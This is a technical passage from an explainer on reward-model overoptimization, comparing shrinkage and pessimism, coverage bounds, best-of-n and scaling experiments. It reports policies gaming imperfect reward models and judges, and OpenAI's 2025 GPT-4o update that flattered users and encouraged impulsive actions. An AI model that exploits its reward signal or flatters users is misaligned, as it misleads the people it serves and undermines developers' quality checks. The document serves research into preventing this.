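The complement m in the last step of the design also affects which response is chosen. If m were 2.0 instead of 1.0, the explanation would score 2.67 and the table of doses 2.72, so the table would be chosen. The average score for the same prompt is a reasonable default for m, because comparisons within a prompt don't show how its scores relate to those of other prompts.

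That average can still contain useful information about quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied using reward models to select training data across many prompts. People had rated 1,512 responses to 378 prompts for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest reward-model scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for all the responses.

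Subtracting each prompt's average score left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six main reward models. About a quarter of the variation in ratings was between prompts, and the subtraction discarded part of it. Shrinking the prompt averages by empirical Bayes before subtracting them also lowered quality. Shrinkage reduced the noise in the averages, but subtracting even a precise average removes real differences between prompts. The proposed design avoids this loss by keeping the prompt's average in the new score.

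A reward model can learn about differences between prompts from labels that include ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. For the larger of the two model sizes, adding this target raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118, although accuracy within prompts was lower (75.3% versus 76.1%).

For best-of-n, the prompt's average may be too high a complement for unusual responses. Suppose labelers compare randomly sampled tables of doses with ordinary answers to the same prompts and prefer the ordinary answers 70% of the time, although the reward model gives both kinds the same average score. The complement for the tables should then be lower by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The table's new score would fall from 2.33 to 1.48, a much larger change than the one the 12 comparisons caused through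 the slope.

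## Shrinking a score compared with penalizing uncertainty

Shrinkage lowers a high score that rests on few labels, but it also raises a low one. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use pessimism, which ranks options by a lower confidence bound:

lower bound = estimate − α × standard error,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Pessimism lowers every score, and most of all those with the least evidence. If the estimate is a posterior mean, the standard error is the posterior standard deviation, τ × √(1 − Z).

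Subtracting the same penalty from the score of every response to a prompt leaves the ranking unchanged, as Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*. Penalizing uncertainty can therefore change the best-of-n choice only when some responses have more evidence than others. The same is true of shrinkage toward a common average. But subtracting one posterior standard deviation from a correct posterior mean doubles its expected squared error, so the penalty is useful only if it leads to better choices.

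### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose true quality has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and a reward model scores several responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Score | Noise variance | Z | Shrunken score | Posterior standard deviation | Lower bound (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.61 | −1.11 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.29 | −0.96 |
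| E | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| G | none | no labels | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

C has a much worse raw score than D, but C's score is based on few labels. Shrinkage moves C's score most of the way to the average and ranks C above D. Pessimism ranks D first, and would do so for any α above about 0.5. If the prior is right, ranking C first is the better choice, because C is the better response in about 60% of such cases and is better by 0.17 on average.

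Pessimism can lower expected quality. E looks very good on thin evidence, while F looks slightly good on strong evidence. Under pessimism we would choose F, whose expected quality is 0.25 points lower than E's.

Nobody has labeled anything like G, so its shrunken score is the average, which puts it above both C and D. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same property in a proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the expected quality of a response that appears in no comparison is the overall mean.

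### Rare harms with a few bad reports

C could be a rare kind of harmful response that has received only a few bad labels. Suppose that harm rates across kinds of response average 2% and that K is 20 labels. Labelers found all three checked examples of one kind harmful, and 200 of 1,000 checked examples of another. Credibility weighting estimates a harm rate of 14.8% for the first kind and 19.6% for the second, so a system that minimizes estimated harm would choose the first, even though all its checked examples were harmful. Pessimism about a harm rate means adding the uncertainty penalty. With the matching beta prior, adding one posterior standard deviation gives 22.0% for the first kind and 20.9% for the second, so the system would choose the second.

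The shrunken estimate is the right one to act on if the prior is correct and only the average outcome matters. For harmful behavior, both conditions are doubtful. One very bad answer may do more damage than many mediocre ones, and the chance that an answer is very bad, with true quality below −1.5, is about 5% for C and 0.2% for D.

The normal prior also assigns little probability to a small group of very bad responses. Suppose that one response in 20 is harmful, with a quality of −3, and that the rest follow the original prior. C then has an 11% chance of being harmful, and its expected quality falls to −0.76. D stays at −0.67 and ranks first without any penalty. Here a better prior has the same effect as penalizing uncertainty, but a developer can hardly estimate the size of a rare harmful group from a handful of labels.

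Pessimism also has a weakness, because it penalizes an unusual poem as much as an unusual set of chemical instructions. If developers already know that a topic is dangerous, they can give that topic a lower complement instead.

### The coverage condition

A short argument explains the appeal of pessimism. Suppose each option's true value lies within b of its estimate, with a different b for each option. Let k be the option with the highest lower bound and let * be the option that is truly best. Then

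value of k ≥ estimate of k − b_k ≥ estimate of * − b_* ≥ value of * − 2b_*.

The first and last steps use the error limits, and the middle step holds because k has the highest lower bound. The loss from choosing k is at most 2b_*, a limit that depends only on how well the data cover the best option. For a greedy rule, which chooses the option with the highest estimate, the limit is b_* + b_k. This includes the uncertainty of the chosen option, which is likely to have a large error because of the optimizer's curse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the pessimistic half of this argument in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard it as folklore.

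Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version for reward models with a linear head on fixed features. Their method finds all the weights that are statistically compatible with the labels, values each policy by the worst of these weights, and picks the policy with the highest such value. Its guarantee depends on the quantity

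‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(s, π*(s))] − v)‖.

Here φ(s, π*(s)) is the feature vector of the best policy's response to prompt s, and E averages over prompts. The vector v is a reference point, and the researchers suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

The coverage condition requires this quantity to be at most some modest number Λ. Labelers must have compared enough responses that differ in the same ways that the best policy's responses differ from the reference point. They don't need to have covered bad responses. If the best answers state drug doses and only 12 comparisons involve doses, Σ is small in that direction and the quantity is large. Σ measures nearly the same evidence as λ in the earlier formula for ridge regularization, so the penalty and the shrinkage respond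 to the same lack of labels. Both also fail in the same way when an unusual response has familiar features.

Under this condition, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most proportional to Λ × √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor across all such problems. But the constant in the bound can be large. If scores can be as high as 5, one factor in it is about 150.

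Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four options in which the greedy policy based on maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, because the extra comparisons may all concern other options. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

This result shows that pessimism can beat maximum likelihood, but not that it beats shrinkage. In the earlier example of three options worth 1, 0 and 0, maximum likelihood ranked the third option first because of a single lucky win. If each option's score has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the most probable scores are about 0.37 for the first option and 0.26 for the third, so shrinkage alone correctly picks the first. With a prior variance of 1, the scores are 0.27 and 0.45, and shrinkage picks the third. Subtracting one posterior standard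 deviation from the third option's lead puts the first option ahead with either prior. Pessimism's main practical advantage here is that it is less sensitive to the prior.

### Coverage and best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose among sampled responses when the reward model is imperfect. They define coverage by comparing the policy one would like to match, π*, with the reference policy that supplies the samples:

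C* = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses y drawn from π*.

If π* always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C* is 100. The reward model's error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error on responses from the reference policy.

A reward model with a small average error can still have a large error on rare responses. If ε is 0.1, the model could be perfect on 99% of responses and wrong by one point on the other 1%. In general, the error on a fraction 1/C* of responses can be as large as ε × √C*. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing can guarantee a loss below a quarter of this amount.

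For best-of-n, their upper bound on the loss has two main parts. The first is roughly proportional to C*/n and falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is proportional to ε × √n and rises with n, because a larger sample reaches rarer responses, on which the error can be larger. They also construct problems in which the loss grows this way. Even with the best choice of n, the loss in the worst case is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring the constants, an ε of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.046 instead of 0.01. Best-of-n matches the better rate, proportional to ε, if π*/π_ref is small for every response and not just on average.

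Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which equals half of (C − 1), where C is the same coverage measure applied to the new policy. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by

max(0, (score − c)/β),

with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Probability rises in proportion to the score, not exponentially. Suppose a rare response, with a reference probability of 1%, gets a mistaken score of 10 and every other response scores 0. With β at 1, the KL penalty lets its probability rise to 99.6%, while the χ² penalty holds it to 10.9%. The guarantee for this method matches the best possible one up to a constant, and it doesn't weaken as n grows. To achieve it, though, a developer has to choose β from ε and C*, which are usually unknown.

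In tests with a small language model on school mathematics, the pessimistic method's advantage appeared mainly with a weak reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, whereas the pessimistic method, with the best β, raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant.

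This form of pessimism discourages any large departure from the reference policy, regardless of how uncertain the reward model is about a particular response. It therefore discourages even well-labeled responses if the reference policy rarely produces them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that it is too conservative toward good responses that are only slightly unusual, and they instead subtract an uncertainty estimate from each response's score.

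### Why neither rule wins everywhere

Xiao and colleagues compare pessimism with its alternatives in a simple setting. There are several options, each with its own number of observations n_i, and a rule ranks them by

observed average + α/√n_i.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when α is zero and optimistic when α is positive. All three kinds of rule have nearly the same worst-case loss, because that loss depends on the option with the fewest observations. That option could be much better or much worse than it looks, and each rule is wrong in one of those cases.

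Which rule does best depends on which options the data cover. Suppose some options are good, the rest are bad, and only some have many observations. If the well-observed options include a good one and no bad ones, pessimism selects a good option, while optimism selects an untried bad one. If the well-observed options are exactly the bad ones, pessimism selects a bad option and optimism selects a good one. For a reward model, the second case could arise if all the labeled answers came from an old, weak policy and the new policy writes better answers of a kind that labelers never saw.

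The second case is unlikely when there are many options. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the others have one observation each, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism at least 99.6% of the time. In simulations with two options, pessimism and optimism were each best in half the cases, and pessimism's share rose quickly as options were added. But Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can stay within a constant factor of the best possible result on every problem.

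These results treat the true values as fixed and concern how badly a rule might do. If we instead average over problems drawn from a known prior, the earlier argument for choosing the highest posterior mean applies, and Aouali and colleagues show that no other rule, including pessimism, does better on average. A simulation in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) found the same, as expected, since it drew its problems from the prior.

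Pessimism may also be unnecessary when the KL penalty is strong. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume rewards between 0 and 1. The best policy then can't multiply any response's probability by more than e^(1/β), so it can't put all its weight on one overestimated response. They prove that plain maximum likelihood needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/loss, the same order as the best pessimistic methods, provided the labels cover the responses the reference policy generates.

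However, the required number of comparisons includes a factor of (1/β) × e^(2/β), which grows about 15,000-fold when β falls from 1 to 0.2. The proof also counts the KL penalty as part of the loss, which rewards a policy for staying near the reference. Their experiments used a β of 1 and compared the greedy rule with optimism, not pessimism. The result is a good reason to skip pessimism when optimization is gentle, but weak support for doing so when β is small. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near familiar responses.

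### Using both

A developer can shrink a score and then subtract a penalty, as the last column of the table does. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Off-Policy Learning from Bandit Feedback*, apply this to many related tasks, such as recommending films to different users. For a single score, their posterior variance is

τ² × (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² × (variance of the estimated complement).

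The second part matters most for groups with little data. Pooling data across users makes the complement more precise, which improves the estimate and reduces the penalty. Their theory shows that pooling helps a pessimistic method, but not whether pessimism helps a method that already pools. More recently, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) tilts a posterior over environment models toward those that give a policy a low value.

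An uncertainty penalty on a shrunken score still depends on the prior. If C's true quality were −3, its shrunken score would average −0.75, which is too high by 2.25, or almost four posterior standard deviations. Subtracting one standard deviation would correct only a small part of the error. Aouali and colleagues show that an interval valid for any fixed true value needs extra width, and more of it when the prior is narrow or the true value could be far from the prior mean. A developer who wants protection from a wrong prior therefore needs a larger penalty than the posterior standard deviation suggests.

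Another way to combine the two is to deliberately set the complement below the average. Lowering it by δ reduces each estimate by (1 − Z) × δ. The posterior variance is τ² × (1 − Z), so this penalty is proportional to the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a complement of −1 in the table, C falls to −1.25 and D to −0.83, so D ranks first. An unlabeled response gets −1, so the complement is easy to interpret as the quality the developer assumes when there is no evidence. F also overtakes E, by 0.08 to −0.25, so the low complement ranks good unusual responses below worse ones, just as the standard penalty does. If labels show that unusual responses are worse than average, a lower complement is a better prior and doesn't cause this problem on average.

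For rare harms, a developer could also shrink in only one direction by using the lower of the raw score and the shrunken score. C would keep its score of −2, and E would still fall to 0.50. However, harmless responses that received a few low labels by chance would keep their low scores until they received more labels.

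## How overoptimization changes with the amount of preference data

Shrinkage and pessimism both correct for scarce labels, so they can reduce overoptimization only to the extent that scarce labels cause it. To measure this, researchers have to train reward models on different amounts of preference data, optimize a policy against each one and check the true quality of the results. Using human raters for this would be very expensive, because the differences are often small and ratings are needed at many stages of optimization.

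Gao and colleagues simulated the labeler with a large gold model, which labeled pairs of responses. They trained a smaller proxy model on those labels, then optimized a policy against the proxy and used the gold model to score the policy's responses throughout optimization.

This design can't detect faults in the labels themselves. If people prefer flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will give flattery high scores, and the experiment will count a flattering answer as a good one. Gao and colleagues consider this their main limitation. They also warn that different reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more than it would with people.

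### Gold scores that rise and then fall

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With the original policy's average gold score set to zero, the results fitted these curves:

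best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 (n of about 1,400). Halving b would double the peak score and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs.

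Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and b was smaller for larger proxies. They attribute b mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. They think a is lower than the proxy's own slope because of regressional Goodhart, the effect of random noise described earlier.

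### More comparisons

More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and optimizing against them raised the gold score little. Above that number, all proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

The researchers checked whether the small data sets had given the proxies too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies were therefore limited by the number of labels rather than the number of training steps.

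The threshold of 2,000 may be specific to this experiment. Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal findings contradict the result that larger models have about the same threshold as smaller ones. They also found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their curves to work out how much optimization a given data set will support.

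After the experiments, they rescaled each proxy's scores to make its predicted preference probabilities more accurate. Like shrinkage with a single Z, this rescaling did not change which responses best-of-n selected, so it did not affect overoptimization.

### A limit on what comparisons can achieve

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of data size. Their model has a large set of possible responses whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the responses' quality, and its KL divergence from the original policy may average at most K. The theorem limits how far the policy's average quality can rise above μ:

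gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit on the data comes from the following argument.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. A response that appears in none of them has an expected quality of μ, because the qualities are independent and the labels therefore contain no information about it. Choosing such a response adds nothing to the average gain.
3. The policy can therefore do no better than to choose the best suitable response among those in the data. Let Z be that response's advantage over μ, or zero if none of them is better than μ.
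4. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (quality − μ)) over the suitable responses in the data. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
5. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of that quantity. The average of Z is therefore at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
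6. The best choice of t makes this σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The limit from K has a similar proof. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy within K of the original can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. The smallest of these bounds is σ × √(2K).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for large M and K, a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this limit, even if the labels are noisy. To construct the policy, they compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank the responses, and choose the best of a random subset whose size depends on K.

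The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With σ at 1 and no limit from K, the largest possible gains are:

| Comparisons | Largest gain if p = 1 | Largest gain if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| 6,000 | 4.33 | 3.10 |
| 60,000 | 4.84 | 3.77 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.17 |

The theory also supports shrinkage. To prove that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use each response's posterior mean as the proxy score. If the prior is correct, as the theory assumes, any policy's average gold score then equals its average proxy score. Limited data eventually stop the gains from growing, but optimizing harder against this proxy never lowers expected quality. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from a flaw this ideal proxy doesn't have, such as giving high scores to responses with little evidence behind them.

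### Testing the formula

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had the gold model compare 300 pairs of responses to each. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached by the responses each proxy selected.

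For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the √(log M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. It still fit well when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

This is good evidence that gains grow much more slowly than √M with the number of comparisons. It doesn't establish the square root, because each fit has only ten data points and log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The smooth curve also begins at 600 comparisons, which suggests that these newer proxies had no threshold near 2,000.

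The fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism in the proof. The test prompts were new, so almost none of the responses the proxies scored had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain on those responses. The proxies did well because they generalized from similar responses. The theory represents this generalization only through p, a rough measure of how much different prompts have in common.

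The same difficulty affects the practical advice, which is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K misses possible improvements, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If K equaled log(pM) exactly, 300,000 comparisons would justify best-of-n with an n of about 815,000 if p is 1, but only about 8,200 if p is 0.01. Nobody has a direct way to measure p. A developer could still use the rate of growth by finding a good n by experiment, then doubling it each time the number of comparisons doubles.

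### The same amount of data with different results

Two reward models trained on equal amounts of data can differ greatly in how well they withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues suggested that reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that test accuracy could be a poor guide to robustness.

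Researchers trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using about 21,800 pairs labeled by a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. Some of the trained judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set. But policies trained on the direct judges' preferences reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

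In one comparison, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 (on a scale like chess ratings) and then fell to 501. With a direct judge of the same size, the peak was 961. The two judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and it may be less reliable on the policies' stories. Still, the number of labels was about the same for both judges, so it can't explain the reversal.

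Overoptimization also occurs without a preference data set. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. A small, cheap judge model checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much provided a gold score on a separate set of questions.

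An 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions reached its peak gold score of 31.2% near step 240 on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The gold score then declined while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores diverge. But the stronger judge, used as the gold standard, is an imperfect measure of quality because its errors could change as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues also found that the weaker judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the stronger judge marked as unmet, and that the policy's answers became more uniform and template-like.

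Randomly dropping criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The cheap judge scored every answer, so there was no shortage of labels. Its errors seem to be mostly systematic, and counting labels would not reveal them.

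### Error and distance from the labels

Reward models might still be least accurate where labels are scarce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why a large total number of labels doesn't rule this out. A reward model trained on an old policy's responses learns the best approximation to people's preferences on those responses. If it can't represent the preferences exactly, a different approximation will usually be better for the new policy's responses, so even unlimited labels on the old policy's responses won't remove the error.

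In the earlier example of answer length, suppose quality peaks at 300 words, nearly all the labeled answers have fewer than 200, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. Even with a million labels, it will give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words. A credibility formula would shrink those scores only if it counted the labels on answers of similar length rather than all the labels.

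Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network and a policy that chooses points on a plane. The reward model ranked points from the original policy accurately. As the policy moved away from the original, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined.

They then tried to correct the problem in language models without new labels, by giving more weight to labeled responses that the current policy is likely to produce. In one summarization test, this raised the policy's win rate, as judged by a gold model, from 59.6% to 71.7%. But most of the improvement may have come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty to a more recent policy, which gave 67.5% even with the old reward model. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which shrinks even a weight of e^100 to about 1.1. These results are therefore weak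 evidence that the improvement came from emphasizing responses the current policy is likely to produce.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers further theoretical support by giving an upper limit on a reward model's error that increases with the shift in the policy. This doesn't establish the size of the effect, because the actual error can stay the same while the upper limit rises.

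Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited a reward model's faults. They then measured how far these responses were, inside their reward model, from the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning. They used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is given the normal spread and correlations of the data. The exploitative responses were clear outliers, while normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to the original ones. This held for four language models and 15 data sets. The result supports using distance as a warning sign, although they measured distance from the original policy's responses and not from the labeled ones.

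*Pessimism's Paradox* reports the opposite pattern, with more overoptimization for policies whose responses were closer to the average training example. Its measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 across the three policies as their responses got closer to that average. But the paper compares only three policies, and its measure is doubtful. The measure divides each score by its starting value, and for one policy the resulting gap between proxy and true performance reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was near zero. Most of the gaps were negative, which by the paper's definition means the proxy had risen less than true performance.

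Missing labels for bad behavior may matter more than distance in general. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports that several models gave high scores to unacceptable behavior and ranked attempts at complex tasks little better than chance. It attributes this to a lack of failed attempts in the training data. But complex tasks are also harder to judge, so the poor rankings on them don't by themselves show that missing failures are the cause.

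The score for an unfamiliar response can still be reliable. In the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* test described earlier, which used questions with checkable answers, the gap between the reward and true accuracy stayed flat as the policy's answers changed.

### Total labels and local density

None of the experiments on data size varied the number of labels in one region while keeping the rest constant. Gao and colleagues took larger samples of the same kinds of comparison, so the number of labels rose in every region. Aouad and colleagues added prompts but always used 300 comparisons for each.

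Suppose 100 out of 100,000 comparisons involve drug doses. Doubling the whole data set would bring that number to 200. Adding 1,000 comparisons about doses would bring it to 1,100 while increasing the total by only 1%. A formula based on the total would predict a much bigger benefit from doubling the data set, even for questions about doses.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning suggests that the position of new labels matters. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, and developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model before each one. Adding up the stages gives

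k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It depends only on b, so retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar responses and leaves the loss from ordinary noise unchanged. This calculation assumes that a and b are the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

A simulated labeler would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could keep the total at 50,000 comparisons but replace 90% of those in one region with comparisons from elsewhere. After optimizing a policy, they could measure how far the proxy overestimates the gold score in that region, then repeat the experiment for other regions. If the overestimate grew reliably as local labels became scarcer, a credibility weight based on those labels could help correct it. Shrinkage would help much less if the overestimate depended mainly on the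 kind of response.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In a deployed product, it is much harder to tell the effects of scarce labels from those of biased ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

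The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The new model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

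Bias in the ratings is a plausible explanation, since users may reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, on its user forum). A rating given right after an answer doesn't capture the consequences of following bad advice. OpenAI probably had many ratings overall, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

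Scarce labels could still have contributed. Users may rarely rate conversations in which agreement does serious harm, such as those about stopping a medication. A reward model might then extrapolate from the many harmless conversations in which users like agreement. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of ratings for each type of conversation or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included a change to how the model uses its memory of a user.

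The two explanations call for different corrections. If ratings of the harmful conversations were accurate but scarce, collecting more would help, and in the meantime a credibility formula could move those scores toward a safer complement. If users reliably preferred harmful agreement, more ratings would increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer, and the credibility weight Z would approach 1. OpenAI could distinguish the two by training reward models on different numbers of ratings from the same type of conversation and comparing their scores with careful expert judgments. Adding ratings should reduce an error caused by scarcity but not one caused by bias.

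## How well reward models estimate their own uncertainty

A credibility weight needs a measure of how much evidence supports each score, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. Researchers can add an uncertainty estimate in several ways, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that it is useful only if it tracks the true epistemic uncertainty.

### What networks do far from their data

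The problem would be easy if networks' uncertainty estimates rose on unfamiliar inputs. Earlier research, mostly on images, gives conflicting evidence about whether they do.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many classifiers built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), become more confident as inputs move far from the training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we keep scaling an input up, it eventually stays in one region. There, the gap between two classes' scores grows in proportion to the scale, unless both scores have the same slope. The predicted probability of the top class therefore approaches 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, delays this but doesn't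 prevent it.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, which pixel values can't. It doesn't directly apply to language models either, because text comes from a fixed vocabulary and the network normalizes its internal values.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often drifted toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This was tested on eight data sets, one of them text. The constant was usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, such as the overall share of each class. Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that an unfamiliar input produces features that match the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants inside the network. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to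 fool the network. That exception matters for reward models because training a policy also involves searching for inputs that get high scores.

The drift resembles shrinkage toward an average, but nobody chose its strength, and it doesn't depend directly on the number of labels. For a reward model trained only on comparisons, the constant that scores drift toward is also arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect the predictions. An unfamiliar response could therefore drift to a score above those of familiar responses to the same prompt.

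Newer experiments on language models suggest that the default value comes from the unfamiliar examples in the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score answers to factual questions as correct (1) or incorrect (0). They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. They kept half of the training answers to familiar questions correct and varied the answers to unfamiliar ones. Scores on new unfamiliar questions moved toward 1 when the training answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct, and toward 0 when they were all incorrect.

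A developer might therefore be able to set the complement for unfamiliar responses by choosing which unfamiliar examples to label. The same researchers found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates when they trained a policy on such scores, which favors a low complement. However, "unfamiliar" here means outside the original model's knowledge, which is different from having few preference labels.

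### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. The models start from different random weights, and sometimes each trains on a different random sample of the comparisons. The ensemble's score is the average of the models' scores, and its uncertainty estimate is their standard deviation.

An ensemble of linear heads shows why disagreement can reveal a lack of labels. Each comparison changes a head's weights only along the difference between the two responses' features. If no comparison involves a drug dose, training never changes the weight on that feature, and each head keeps its random starting value. The heads then agree about length, which thousands of comparisons determine, and disagree about doses. They disagree more about doses if the developer spread the starting values more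 widely, so that spread acts as a prior.

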